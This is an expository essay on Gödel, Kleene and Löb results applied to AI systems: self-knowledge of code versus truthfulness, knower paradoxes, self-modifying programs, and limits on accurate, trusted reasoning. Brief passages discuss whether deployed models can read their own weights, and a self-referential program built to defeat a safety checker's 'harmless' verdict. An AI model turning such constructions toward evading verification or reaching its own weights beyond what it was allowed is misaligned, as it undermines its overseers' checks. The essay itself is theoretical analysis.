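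Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use Kleene's theorem to define what they call an introspective program. They start with a procedure that simulates a given program for at most T steps, so that the simulation always finishes. The theorem then yields a program that applies this procedure to its own code. They add an evaluator, which scores the record of the simulation, and a modifier, which uses the score to rewrite the code. The program therefore examines the start of its own run and outputs a changed version of itself. In their standard form, it consists of a working part and a complete description of that part, from which it can reconstruct its whole text.

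They also prove that a finite, self-contained program needs a structure of this kind to be able to make arbitrary changes to itself. The "self-contained" condition matters for AI systems because an agent that can read a description of itself from a file on disk doesn't need to contain one.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish a language model's weights from the software around the model, to which they say Kleene's theorem applies directly. They argue that because the weights are numerical and not symbolic, a model could represent them only approximately, with errors that build up with each round of self-modification. This is a fair worry about a network that tries to reproduce its weights from memory. But a weight file has finitely many bits, and ordinary software can copy it exactly. Kleene's theorem applies to the file and the software together, as it does to any other program.

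### A trillion weights and one context window

Size is a more practical obstacle. Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens and a trillion weights stored as 16-bit numbers, which take up two terabytes. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 16.6 bits, so even the most compact encoding needs roughly one token per weight. The weights would then fill a million windows, with no room left for instructions or reasoning. In ordinary decimal notation, they would fill several times as many. The system could read one window after another, but it would have to summarise or discard each before reading the next.

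The network uses its weights to process the contents of its context window whenever it produces a token, but their values do not appear in the window as text.

An agent with the right tools can inspect its weights file without reading it token by token. A short Python program can open the file, look up particular entries, compute statistics on them, or run the network on test inputs. Such a system has its code in the sense Benacerraf requires, since its tools can recover the whole program. It still couldn't fit its own Gödel sentence into its context window, because the standard construction puts the code into the sentence. The sentence would be at least sixteen trillion binary digits long unless someone found a much shorter description of the weights.

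Engineers usually identify large files by a hash, a short string that a fixed procedure computes from the file's contents. A 256-bit hash fits into a context window, but it is not a code, because nobody can recover the weights from it. A system that knows only the hash of its weights is in much the same position as Benacerraf's reasoner with an opaque name for its machine.

### Reaching the file and recognising it

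Few deployed systems seem able to read their own weights. If users reach a model through a company's website or programming interface, the weights sit on the company's servers, and the network receives only tokens. The model's tools can't open the weight file unless the company permits it. Zhang and colleagues found no established evidence that deployed language models can access and control their own weights. One system they discuss, the Gödel Agent, rewrites the software that directs it but not the model that the software calls.

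Some developers publish their models' weights. A user can then run such a model as an agent on a computer that stores the weights and let it read the disk. An agent with internet access could also download a copy. Whether a system can access its own weights therefore depends mostly on permissions and storage, which people can change.

A system that can read a file of weights cannot tell from the contents alone whether the file is its own. Comparing hashes helps only if the system also knows the hash of the weights the server loaded, which it has to get from the server's software. Test runs are not conclusive either. A file that gives the same answers as the system to a thousand questions may still be a variant trained a little further on one narrow subject. If the answers differ, the file may still be the right one, because the test may have used different decoding settings or rounded differently.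 Developers also compress models by storing each weight with fewer bits, and whether a compressed copy counts as the system's own weights depends on the purpose. For Benacerraf's argument it is a different program, though it might assert the same statements.

A quine needs no evidence of this kind, because its construction guarantees that the text it prints is its own. The guarantee holds only while the description matches the working part, so the modifying programs of Zhang and colleagues regenerate the description after every edit. If somebody changed only the working part, the program could go on printing its predecessor's code. Similarly, an agent's notes on its own configuration can become outdated when a developer updates the underlying model.

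## Knowing one's code or knowing one's truthfulness

Benacerraf's derivation implies that if an AI system has its exact code, is right that the code is its own, and asserts only truths, then it cannot prove that it asserts only truths. Later logicians restated the problem as one about knowledge, in a formal language that makes each assumption explicit, and found that a truthful machine can know exactly which program it is or know that it is truthful, but not both.

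### Epistemic arithmetic

Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, defines a machine's knowledge as the statements it would list if asked for everything it knows and left to run undisturbed. This definition avoids the question of whether the machine is conscious. An agent is factive if everything it knows is true. A machine that lists nothing is factive because its list contains no false statements, while a machine that lists every statement is not.

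Epistemic arithmetic, a language that Shapiro introduced in 1985, lets a machine make claims about its own knowledge. It adds one symbol, K, to the language of PA. Kφ means "I know φ", where φ can be any statement, including one that already contains K. The axioms for K are those of Reinhardt's operator, written in symbols:

- **Logical truths:** Kφ, whenever φ is a truth of logic.
- **Closure under inference:** K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ). An agent that knows "if φ then ψ" and also knows φ knows ψ.
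- **Factivity:** Kφ → φ.
- **Knowing that one knows:** Kφ → KKφ.

The agent also knows each of these axioms and each axiom of PA, with induction extended to properties that involve K. In particular, it knows its own factivity, K(Kφ → φ). This is a stronger assumption than Kφ → φ. The machine that lists PA's theorems satisfies Kφ → φ if PA is sound, but not K(Kφ → φ).

### Why a machine cannot know both

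Let e be a machine's code. The machine knows its code if, for every statement φ, it knows

Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e,

which means "I know φ exactly if program e prints φ". By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ⌜G⌝ ∉ W_e, so G is true exactly if program e never prints it. Reinhardt first proved that such a machine cannot also know its own factivity. Alexander's shorter proof runs roughly as follows:

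1. The machine knows PA, so it knows that G is true exactly if program e never prints G.
2. It knows its code, so it knows that program e prints G exactly if it knows G. Putting the two together, it knows G ↔ ¬KG.
3. Suppose it also knows its own factivity, and in particular KG → G. It can then reason: "If I know G, then G is true, and so I do not know G. Therefore I do not know G."
4. By step 2, "I do not know G" is equivalent to G. The machine knows every premise it has used, so by closure it knows both "I do not know G" and G.
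5. Since it knows G, the statement "I do not know G" is false. But the machine knows that statement too, and whatever it knows is true. This is a contradiction.

Step 3 applies factivity to only one sentence, an ordinary statement about numbers. The contradiction therefore remains even if the machine's claim of truthfulness covers only arithmetic.

Logicians often summarise the result as "a machine cannot know its own code", which leaves out the condition that the machine also knows its own factivity. Alexander traces the omission to Reinhardt's setup, in which the agent knows all the axioms, including factivity. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2023) describes another way the assumption gets in. Many logics of knowledge have a rule of necessitation, by which the agent knows whatever the logic can prove. If factivity is an axiom of such a logic,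 it has a one-line proof, so the agent knows it.

### Knowing that one is truthful

A machine can know its own factivity if it does not know its code. Alexander builds such a machine by taking the axioms above, without Kφ → KKφ, and having it list everything that follows from them. To show that the axioms are true of this machine, he provisionally reads Kφ as "φ is true, and φ follows from the axioms". Factivity is then true by definition, and the other axioms are easy to check. Everything that follows from true axioms is true, so the condition "φ is true" is redundant, and Kφ means that the machine lists φ. Factivity is one of the axioms, so the machine knows it.

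This argument fails if we add an axiom that gives the machine's code. Under the provisional reading, that axiom is correct only if everything on the list is true, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

By Carlson's theorem, which confirmed a conjecture of Reinhardt's, such a machine can also know that it has some code, though not which one.

Alexander (2013), in *Fast-collapsing theories*, helps explain why an agent can know both that it has some code and that it is truthful. He shows that a truthful agent remains truthful when taught its own truthfulness, provided that its other knowledge is "generic". Roughly, this means that its knowledge stays true however much more the agent learns. "I have some code" is generic, because an agent that learns another fact still has some code. "My code is e" is not, because an agent that learns a new fact then knows something that program e does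 not print. If we tell a machine that knows its exact code that it is truthful, that code may therefore become out of date.

### A machine that knows its own code

Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, proved that a truthful machine can know its own code if it does not know that it is truthful. All four axioms for K are true of his machine, and it knows the logical truths, the closure axiom, the axiom about knowing that one knows, and all of PA. He drops only the assumption that it knows the factivity axiom, which says that whatever it knows is true.

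Adding the statement "my code is e" to what program e knows would produce a different program. Alexander gets around this with Kleene's recursion theorem:

1. For each number n, he writes down a set of axioms Σ(n). It contains PA and the axioms for K except factivity. It also contains, for every statement φ, the axiom "I know φ exactly if program n lists φ". Finally, whenever φ is an axiom in the set, so is Kφ.
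2. Given n, a computer can generate everything that follows from Σ(n). There is therefore a computable procedure f such that program f(n) lists exactly these consequences.
3. By the recursion theorem, there is a number n for which programs n and f(n) list the same statements.

For this n, program n lists exactly what follows from Σ(n). The machine is program n, and Kφ, read as "the machine knows φ", means that φ follows from Σ(n). Σ(n) includes the claim that the machine knows exactly what program n lists.

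The machine is factive if each axiom is true on this reading of K. The axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers, including induction, which holds for every property. Logical truths follow from any set of axioms, and the consequences of a set are closed under inference. The axioms about the code are true because of how we chose n. If φ is an axiom, then φ follows from Σ(n), so Kφ is true. For Kφ → KKφ, suppose that φ follows from Σ(n), and so from finitely many of its axioms. The machine's axioms imply that it knows each of these axioms and knows that they imply φ, so Kφ also follows from Σ(n). All the axioms are therefore true, so everything the machine knows is true.

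The machine does not know this about itself. By the first two steps of the earlier proof, it knows G ↔ ¬KG for the sentence G that belongs to program n. If it knew G, G would be true, and so the machine would not know G, which is a contradiction. So it does not know G, which makes G true. If it knew KG → G, it could derive G as before, so it does not know KG → G either, even though this conditional is true.

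The machine can't carry out the proof we just gave that it is truthful, because the proof uses the concept of truth for every sentence in the machine's language, and by a theorem of Alfred Tarski no formula of that language can define this concept. A system with a richer language could carry out the proof, but its program would not be program n.

The machine can still learn a good deal else about itself from its code. For example, it can work out the code of a program that lists exactly the Turing machines it knows will run for ever. An agent that knows only that it has some code cannot write that program down.

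### Machines that know about one another

One machine can also know the code and truthfulness of another. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, studies ordered infinite families of machines. The order is well-founded if it has no endless descending sequence, as in a company where every chain from manager to subordinate eventually ends.

For any well-founded order that a computer can list, he constructs two families:

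- Every machine knows the exact codes of all the machines, including its own, and knows that the machines below it are truthful.
- Every machine knows that it and the machines below it are truthful. It knows the exact codes of the machines below it, and that every machine has some code.

The proof for the family with all the codes uses the recursion theorem as before and then works up the order. A machine at the bottom produces no statements about any machine's truthfulness, so the argument for a single machine applies. A machine higher up produces statements of truthfulness only for machines that the proof has already covered.

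The family in which machines know their own truthfulness is harder, because even the axiom "if I know that 1 = 0, then 1 = 0" is true only if all the machine's axioms, including this one, are consistent together. Alexander extends a method of Carlson's that divides a machine's knowledge into levels, where each level includes claims of truthfulness only about lower levels. He then shows that erasing the levels leaves the machine's knowledge unchanged.

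The order cannot contain a loop. Suppose A and B know each other's exact codes, and each knows that the other is truthful. If B knows a statement φ, then A can run B's program until it prints φ and so learn that B knows φ. Since A knows that B is truthful, A then knows φ too. This means A knows everything B knows, including A's own code and truthfulness, and we have already seen that this is impossible. Two AI systems that inspect each other's programs therefore cannot both gain this kind of knowledge of the other's truthfulness.

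Endless chains are also impossible if the machines know some basic facts about ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) represents ordinals by programs. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. If all of a program's outputs stand for ordinals, the program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all of them. For example, a program that prints programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on stands for ω, the first infinite ordinal.

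Suppose machine A knows machine B's code and knows that B is truthful. A can write a program that prints every program that B knows to stand for an ordinal. Since A knows that B is right about all of these, A knows that its new program also stands for an ordinal. This ordinal is greater than any that B can name in this way. An endless chain of machines, each knowing the next one's code and truthfulness, is therefore impossible, because it would give an endless descending sequence of ordinals, and no such sequence exists. This also limits chains in which each system vouches for a successor.

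If A and B are the same machine, the argument shows that A can name an ordinal greater than any it can name, which is a contradiction. This is another proof that a machine that knows about ordinals cannot know both its code and its truthfulness, and it does not use a sentence like G. Without the facts about ordinals, Alexander proves that his families exist for some orders with endless descending sequences. The proof is indirect and does not produce an example.

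### Knowledge as an operator or a predicate

Reinhardt made K an operator to escape the paradox in Benacerraf's premises. Making K a predicate, K(⌜φ⌝), brings back essentially the same problem, which logicians call the knower paradox, though a predicate may seem more natural for an AI system, which stores statements as text and text as numbers.

*A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (Gorbow 2023) gives the two standard versions of the paradox. Richard Montague proved in 1963 that PA becomes inconsistent if we add the factivity schema K(⌜φ⌝) → φ and the rule that the agent knows whatever the system proves. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence D with D ↔ ¬K(⌜D⌝). Factivity is enough to prove D, as in Benacerraf's appendix, and by the rule the agent then knows D, which makes D false. David Kaplan and Montague proved a similar result in 1960 without the rule. They assumed instead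 that the agent knows its own factivity and that PA's deductions preserve its knowledge, and used a sentence that is true exactly if the agent knows it to be false.

Neither version mentions a machine or a code. Making K an operator prevents the diagonal lemma from producing D, but a machine that knows Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e can express its knowledge as a property of numbers, to which the lemma applies. The incompatibility proof is the knower paradox with the code supplying the self-reference, so using an operator does not protect a system that knows its code from the paradox.

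Alexander and Pedersen use an operator K for knowledge and assume a paradoxical sentence as an axiom, p ↔ K¬p, which makes p true exactly when the agent knows that p is false. If p were true, the agent would know ¬p, and by factivity p would be false, so p is false. But the agent knows all the premises of this argument, so it knows ¬p, which makes p true. They restore consistency by keeping factivity, Kφ → φ, and dropping K(Kφ → φ), the assumption that the agent knows factivity holds. Alexander made the same change for his machine. Similar changes resolve versions of the surprise exam paradox and of Fitch's paradox, which concerns whether we could come to know every truth. Alexander and Pedersen present their change as one possible solution, since dropping a different assumption can also restore consistency.

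Gorbow keeps the predicate and the rule that the agent knows whatever the system proves. He replaces factivity, K(⌜φ⌝) → φ, with the single axiom "every sentence the agent knows is true", where "true" is a further predicate, T. His system can pass from a proof of φ to a proof of T(⌜φ⌝) and back, but it does not have T(⌜φ⌝) → φ as a general principle. The proof of the paradox fails because the agent can no longer reason "if I know D, then D". The system is consistent, but it extends Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard's theory of truth, which has the considerable drawback of being omega-inconsistent.

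Gorbow's solution does not help a system that knows its code. He points out that if the system can prove that the agent doesn't know a contradiction, it can't also prove that the agent knows everything the system proves. If it could prove both, it would prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out. A machine that correctly identified its knowledge with the output of its own program would face this same limit.

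### Is belief in one's own soundness the culprit?

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no formal system captures human reasoning. Suppose I am the formal system F. I know that I am sound, so I know that F together with the statement "I am F" is sound, and hence that the Gödel sentence of this larger system is true. The larger system cannot prove that sentence. But if I am F, I am equivalent to the larger system, so I should not be able to prove it either. Penrose blamed the contradiction on the assumption that I am F.

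Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replied that belief in one's own soundness causes trouble even without that assumption. He credits the central argument to Daryl McCullough, and it adapts a result of Löb's. Let B(A) mean that the system believes A. Chalmers assumes that the system can do the reasoning of PA and that:

- if the system can assert A, it can assert that it believes A;
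- it knows that its beliefs are closed under inference;
- it knows that if it believes A, it believes that it believes A;
- it asserts that it does not believe any contradiction.

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G with G ↔ ¬B(G). The system can reason that if it believed G, it would believe that it believes G, and would also believe that it does not, since that follows from G. It would then believe a contradiction. Since it asserts that it believes no contradiction, it asserts that it does not believe G. This is equivalent to G, so it asserts G, and therefore asserts that it believes G, which contradicts its earlier assertion. The argument does not require the system to be a machine, or even its beliefs to be true.

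Chalmers concluded that we should give up the assumption that we know, beyond any doubt, that we are sound. However, Carlson's machine knows its own factivity, and hence knows that it does not know any contradiction. It satisfies the counterparts of all four assumptions, and it is consistent. It has no sentence G, because K is an operator for it and it does not know its code. Belief in one's own soundness leads to a contradiction only if the system can also refer to its own beliefs in the right way. A system that knows its code can do this, so Chalmers is right about which assumption such a system has to give up. Alexander's machine satisfies the first three assumptions, and it does not know that it is consistent.

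In the blog post *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (with comments from December 2025 onwards), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says he thinks our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent, like our concept of truth, and cannot support a serious philosophical argument. He starts from the knower paradox. I know the axioms of PA and one instance of factivity, and from these I can prove a sentence G. It seems I could come to know G by following the proof, but the same premises imply that I do not know G. The easiest way out is to deny that I come to know G by proving it. Lucas's argument against mechanism relies on much the same assumption, that we know what we can prove, so Schwarz thinks we should distrust it too.

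One commenter objected that the paradox is very close to the liar paradox. If we replace "I know A" with "A is true and the sky is blue", very similar reasoning seems to prove that the sky is not blue. This suggests that the paradox comes from truth, which is part of the concept of knowledge, and not from anything specific to knowing.

Schwarz also gives a version for belief, which does not require beliefs to be true. Suppose a machine can list my mathematical beliefs and they are consistent with PA. Then PA combined with those beliefs cannot prove the arithmetical statement that this combination is consistent. Schwarz took this to show that I cannot consistently believe that my mathematical beliefs are consistent. The same commenter pointed out that a person whose only mathematical belief is "0 = 0" could believe this in ordinary words without believing the arithmetical statement. Schwarz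 conceded the gap but still suspects there is a real paradox.

His objection has force against arguments that rely on our ordinary idea of knowledge, such as Lucas's, but less against Alexander's theorem. There, Kφ means that a certain program lists φ, and Alexander proves that the program is factive. In his 2020 paper, Alexander no longer writes about knowing agents, only about theories that refer to themselves. His mathematics holds on either reading, but it is unclear how much it implies about systems whose knowledge is not such a list.

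### What the idealisation assumes

No actual model is much like these machines. Alexander describes his idealised agent as a system in an empty room, with no stimulus or reward, that does nothing but list theorems for ever. It learns nothing from outside the room, and it knows infinitely many axioms and every consequence of what it knows, however long the derivation. A language model works on text that people supply, and it may accept φ and "if φ then ψ" and still reject ψ.

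Factivity is an even more demanding assumption, because a single false statement violates it. The axioms also allow no degrees of confidence, since a statement is either on the list or not. "I am right about arithmetic 99.9 per cent of the time" therefore does not count as a weaker form of knowing one's factivity, though a system that knows its exact code can still have good evidence for such a claim.

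A real model can also print its exact code followed by "everything I know is true". The theorem does not prevent this, since the model need not draw the consequences. But if the model also accepts PA, and the code does belong to a program that lists everything the model's statements imply, then those statements contradict one another, even if the model never derives the contradiction.

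## Löb's theorem and general trust in one's own proofs

The claim "everything I know is true" covers all of a system's knowledge at once. A system could instead make a more modest claim about one statement P at a time, such as "if I prove P, then P". The reflection principle of a system T is the schema "if T proves P, then P", with one instance for each statement P. By Löb's theorem, T can prove an instance only if it can also prove P, even though it seems that T ought to accept every instance, since the point of a proof is to establish its conclusion.

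### Henkin's question

A Gödel sentence is true exactly if T does not prove it. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite kind of sentence, H, which is true exactly if T proves it. H is true if T proves it and false if T doesn't, so Gödel's argument yields no contradiction in either case and does not settle whether T proves H.

Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that T proves H. His first version dealt only with H, but a referee suggested the more general result that whenever T proves "if T proves P, then P", it also proves P. This result covers H because T proves "if T proves H, then H", which is half of the equivalence that defines H.

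Löb also described a paradox in ordinary language that works in almost the same way. Let A be any sentence, such as "the moon is made of cheese", and let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A". Suppose B is true. Then its condition holds, so A is true. We have shown that if B is true, then A is true. But that is B itself, so B is true, and therefore A is too. The argument works for every A and does not use negation.

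In the theorem, "T proves" replaces "is true". The paradox then fails at one step, because we can't in general infer A from "T proves A". If T proves "if T proves A, then A", we can take this step for A, and the rest of the argument works.

### The derivation

Write □A for Prov_T(⌜A⌝), the arithmetical statement that T has a proof of A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out the proof using the diagonal lemma and three facts about PA, which also hold for any formal system T that extends it:

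- D1: If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: T proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because T can check any actual proof. D2 holds because a proof of A → B followed by a proof of A gives a proof of B, and T can prove that this always works. D3 holds because the argument for D1 can be carried out inside T.

Now suppose that T proves □P → P. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L that is true exactly if "T proves L" implies P. T then proves each of the following lines:

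1. L ↔ (□L → P), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(L → (□L → P)), by applying D1 to one half of line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → P), from line 2 by D2.
4. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 3 by D2 again.
5. □L → □□L, by D3.
6. □L → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → P, from line 6 and the assumption □P → P.
8. L, from lines 1 and 7.
9. □L, from line 8 by D1.
10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

The proof uses the assumption about P only at line 7, so T proves the first six lines for any P. By line 1, T proves P → L, so by D1 and D2 it also proves □P → □L. Together with line 6, this makes □L and □P equivalent in T. Replacing □L with □P in line 1 then gives L ↔ (□P → P), so the self-referential sentence L is equivalent to the instance of the reflection principle that we started with.

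T can also carry out the whole argument, so it proves □(□P → P) → □P. In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that this formula, D2, propositional logic, and the rule that T proves □A whenever it proves A together yield everything PA can prove about its own provability in a language with only □ and the logical connectives. They do not yield □A → A in general.

### Consistency as a special case

Let P be the statement 0 = 1. T proves that 0 and 1 are different, so within T the conditional □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to "not □(0 = 1)", which is Con(T). Löb's theorem then implies the second incompleteness theorem, that if T proves Con(T), it proves 0 = 1.

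We can also derive Löb's theorem from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □P → P, and let T′ be T with the added axiom "not P". T′ then proves "not □P", the statement that T has no proof of P. If T has no proof of P, adding "not P" to T cannot cause a contradiction. We can formalize this reasoning in T′, so T′ proves its own consistency. By the second theorem, T′ is inconsistent. This means "not P" contradicts T, so T proves P.

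### What a consistent system cannot accept about itself

A consistent theory T proves □P → P exactly when it proves P, in which case the conditional is trivial. T doesn't prove "if T proves that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5", because it doesn't prove that 2 + 2 = 5. The conditional can also be unprovable when P is true. PA, for example, doesn't prove it for a strengthened form of Ramsey's theorem, a true result about colouring finite sets of numbers that PA cannot prove. PA can prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture.

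If T proves every instance of its own reflection principle, then by Löb's theorem it proves every statement. A consistent T therefore cannot prove every instance.

A different system can include this general trust in PA's proofs. If PA is sound, we can add every instance of "if PA proves P, then P" to PA and get a larger sound system, which proves Con(PA). But the larger system can prove more than PA, and its new axioms cover only PA's proofs. We can repeat the step, and each system then covers the proofs of all the earlier ones but not its own. Majumdar cites Löb's theorem as a reason why generative models will always leave some logical tasks unsolved as they expand. In a sequence like this one, though, the next system always proves any instance that the current system cannot prove about its own proofs.

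### Reasoners in place of formal systems

The derivation uses only the three facts about proof and the sentence L, so it applies to anything for which these hold. In 1986 the logician Raymond Smullyan pointed out a parallel between systems that prove statements and reasoners who believe them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies this parallel to the standard logics of knowledge and belief. Here □A means "the agent believes A". The usual logic of belief has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction, and a rule that the agent believes whatever the logic proves. The agent therefore believes "if I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it believes that 0 = 1. The usual logics of knowledge contain "if the agent knows A, then A" for every A. The agent knows each of these conditionals, so by Löb's theorem it knows every statement, including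 the false ones.

These logics are consistent as long as their language has no sentence like L. Ahrenbach argues that a logic for humanlike agents has to include such sentences, because people can think about them. He adds that many of these logics already include self-reference, since they define common knowledge of a fact by a sentence C that is equivalent to "the fact holds, and everybody knows C". But C is true only if people know it, whereas L is true if the agent does not know it. A logic can include sentences like C and stay consistent, so their presence is no reason to expect L.

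Ahrenbach thinks that one of the axioms must be given up, but he is reluctant to reject the principle that whatever we know is true, because philosophers have nearly always accepted it. Löb's theorem does not require rejecting it. It's enough to drop the assumption that the agent knows the general principle about itself, as Alexander and Pedersen did.

### Checking a proof and vouching for proofs

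People who say that a model verifies its own reasoning may mean that it checks one derivation, endorses every derivation of a certain kind, or endorses itself as a whole. Löb's theorem affects these very differently.

A system can check a particular derivation of P step by step without running into Löb's theorem, although a faulty checker can still get the answer wrong. For any particular number n, T proves "if n is the number of a proof of P, then P". If n is the number of such a proof, its steps derive P in T, and if it isn't, T can establish this by calculation. Löb's theorem concerns the statement that *some* number is the number of a proof of P, without specifying which.

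We may find a proof of □P in T before we find a proof of P. If T is 1-consistent, it proves P whenever it proves □P, so adding a rule that infers P from □P gives no new theorems. But T cannot prove every instance of □P → P, which would justify the rule.

A system can safely endorse every derivation of a certain kind if the kind is suitably limited, for example by restricting the axioms. PA proves "if Q proves P, then P" for every P, where Q is the weak system of arithmetic without induction. But if a system T endorses every proof in a system S that can prove everything T can, both systems are inconsistent, whether or not T can prove that S is this strong. T proves Con(S), so S proves it too, and the inconsistency follows much as in Benacerraf's derivation.

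Limiting T's trust in its own proofs to those with simple conclusions does not help, because some simple statements are false. Suppose that, for every simple sum, T proves that if the sum is provable in T, then it is true. "2 + 2 = 5" is a simple sum, so T proves "if T proves that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5". By Löb's theorem, T then proves that 2 + 2 = 5.

T can endorse its own proofs up to a given length if it may use longer proofs to do so. If the same limit applies to both and is large enough, a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proof searches applies. A participant mentions this version in the online discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, lecture notes on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI safety.

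An AI system's endorsement of itself as a whole meets the obstacle if the system presents the endorsement as proved and the endorsement covers proofs that rely on it. One participant in the same discussion suggested that an AI system could take an action whenever it can prove, assuming its own decisions are reliable, that the action is good. Another replied that a formal system that assumes its own consistency is inconsistent. Such a system could prove any action to be the best one.

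A third participant had in mind a rule under which the system reasons from its original axioms and acts if it can prove "if those axioms are consistent, this action is good". The rule is harmless if the axioms are sound, because the consistency assumption covers only the original axioms and not the reasoning that uses it. In effect, the system acts on what T plus Con(T) can prove, and it has no proof that T plus Con(T) is consistent.

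### Accurate, trusted and human-level systems

Löb's theorem is about formal systems, and it is often unclear which statements count as a language model's theorems. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, get a related result without this difficulty, because they look only at the answers a system gives. In their setting, an AI system receives a problem and either answers it or abstains, for example by answering "don't know". It may use randomness. They define three properties:

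- **Accuracy:** The system never gives a wrong answer. If it uses randomness, every answer that it gives with a probability above zero must be correct.
- **Trust:** A group of people trust the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. They may base this on a proof or on testing, and they may be mistaken.
- **Human-level reasoning:** Whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system solves that problem with a probability above zero.

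They prove that no system has all three. The main example is program verification. A program is well-behaved if it halts on every input, and the system A must answer "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know".

Suppose first that A always finishes and uses no randomness. The proof uses a short program, Gödel_program, which obtains its own text as a quine does and runs A on it. If A outputs "well-behaved", the program loops forever. Otherwise it returns 0 and stops.

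1. If A answers "well-behaved", the program loops for ever, so the answer is wrong. An accurate A therefore does not give this answer.
2. If A does not answer "well-behaved", the program stops at once, so it *is* well-behaved. An accurate A therefore can't answer "not well-behaved" either, and has to abstain.
3. People who trust A assume that it is accurate. They can follow the first two steps and prove that the program is well-behaved, so they can solve a problem that A cannot.

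If A may run forever or use randomness, Gödel_program cannot simply run A and wait. The general version therefore takes two inputs, a program P and a text R that is supposed to be a complete record of a run of A on P. If R is not a valid record, or does not end with "well-behaved", the program returns 0. Otherwise it runs P on the pair (P, R) and returns "Not" followed by P's output.

If A is accurate, Gödel_program always halts, because checking a record takes finitely many steps and the program runs P only when A has correctly judged that P halts on every input. Suppose there were a valid record R in which A calls Gödel_program well-behaved. Given its own text and R, the program would have to return "Not" followed by its own output, which is impossible for a program that halts. So no such record exists, and A never calls Gödel_program well-behaved, whatever its random choices.

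Panigrahy and Sharan state this last step for any A, but it requires A to be accurate. A system that labels every program well-behaved will approve Gödel_program. The program then calls itself endlessly and never returns, so the system's answer is wrong, but there is no contradiction. Their theorem assumes accuracy, so it is unaffected.

### Safety checks and time limits

The same construction works for other properties of a program's behaviour, such as whether it ever does something harmful. We write a program that runs A on the program's own text, does something harmful if A answers "harmless", and does nothing harmful otherwise. If A is accurate, always finishes and does nothing harmful while running, then the program is harmless but A cannot certify it as harmless, and people who trust A can prove this.

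Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit. This matters because a network with a fixed window is equivalent to a finite table, and incompleteness puts no limit on what we can prove about a finite table. For a fixed number of steps N, a program queries A on whether the program itself will still be running after N steps. If A outputs yes, the program stops at once. Otherwise, it loops forever.

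If A answered "it will still be running" well before step N, the program would stop before step N, making the answer wrong. If A answered that the program will halt in time, the program would loop forever, again making the answer wrong. An accurate A therefore has to abstain unless it runs for almost N steps, while people who trust A can prove in a few lines that the program will still be running. If N is 10¹⁸, a computer running a billion steps a second needs about 32 years to reach N. A could in principle find the answer by running that long, but assuming that it is accurate doesn't let it answer sooner.

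### Calibrated systems

Panigrahy and Sharan then weaken the requirement of accuracy to calibration. If a calibrated system answers "halts" to some program with a probability p above zero, the program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p. The same applies to "does not halt".

Their program for this case runs A on the program's own text many times and compares how often A answers "halts" with how often a fair coin comes up heads. It uses a statistical procedure that identifies the more frequent result with at least 99 per cent reliability. If "halts" is more frequent, the program loops for ever, and otherwise it stops. There are four possibilities for p:

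- If p is above 0.5, the program halts at most 1 per cent of the time. Calibration requires more than 25 per cent.
- If p is exactly 0.5, there is no difference for the procedure to find. It finishes at most 10 per cent of the time, which is again too seldom.
- If p is between 0 and 0.5, the program halts at least 99 per cent of the time. Calibration requires less than 75 per cent.
- If p is 0, the program also halts at least 99 per cent of the time, and calibration doesn't require anything of an answer that A never gives.

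A calibrated system that always finishes therefore never answers "halts" for this program, although the program nearly always halts. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system always abstains. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because their definition allows the system to answer "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time.

Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of calibration is also much stricter than the usual one. We normally call a weather forecaster calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain, even if she is badly wrong about a particular day. Panigrahy and Sharan require a match for every program, so their result does not apply to a system that is calibrated only on average.

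### A system that trusts itself

Panigrahy and Sharan consider people who trust a system. Their construction can also be applied to a system that trusts itself, though this is an inference from their theorem and not a claim they make. Suppose that A always finishes, uses no randomness, has its own code and assumes that it is accurate. It can write down Gödel_program and follow the proof that the program is well-behaved if A is accurate. Suppose it therefore answers "well-behaved". When the program runs A on the same text, A gives the same answer, and the program loops forever. A is wrong because it relied on its own accuracy.

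If A abstains instead, the program halts, and A has said nothing false. A can still prove "if I am accurate, this program is well-behaved", and only has to keep the condition.

The reasoning resembles Löb's theorem. The program is well-behaved exactly if A does not approve it, so "this program is well-behaved" acts as a Gödel sentence for A. A went wrong by relying on a single instance of the reflection principle, "if I approve this program, it is well-behaved". Löb's theorem applies to an ideal system that draws every consequence of its axioms, but this argument applies directly to real software because it only requires A to answer one question.

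For this argument, A may not need to read its weights. An agent that can call itself over a network could write a short Python program that sends the program's own source code to the model and loops forever if the model answers "well-behaved". The result then depends on the server, since the company could replace the model between two calls.

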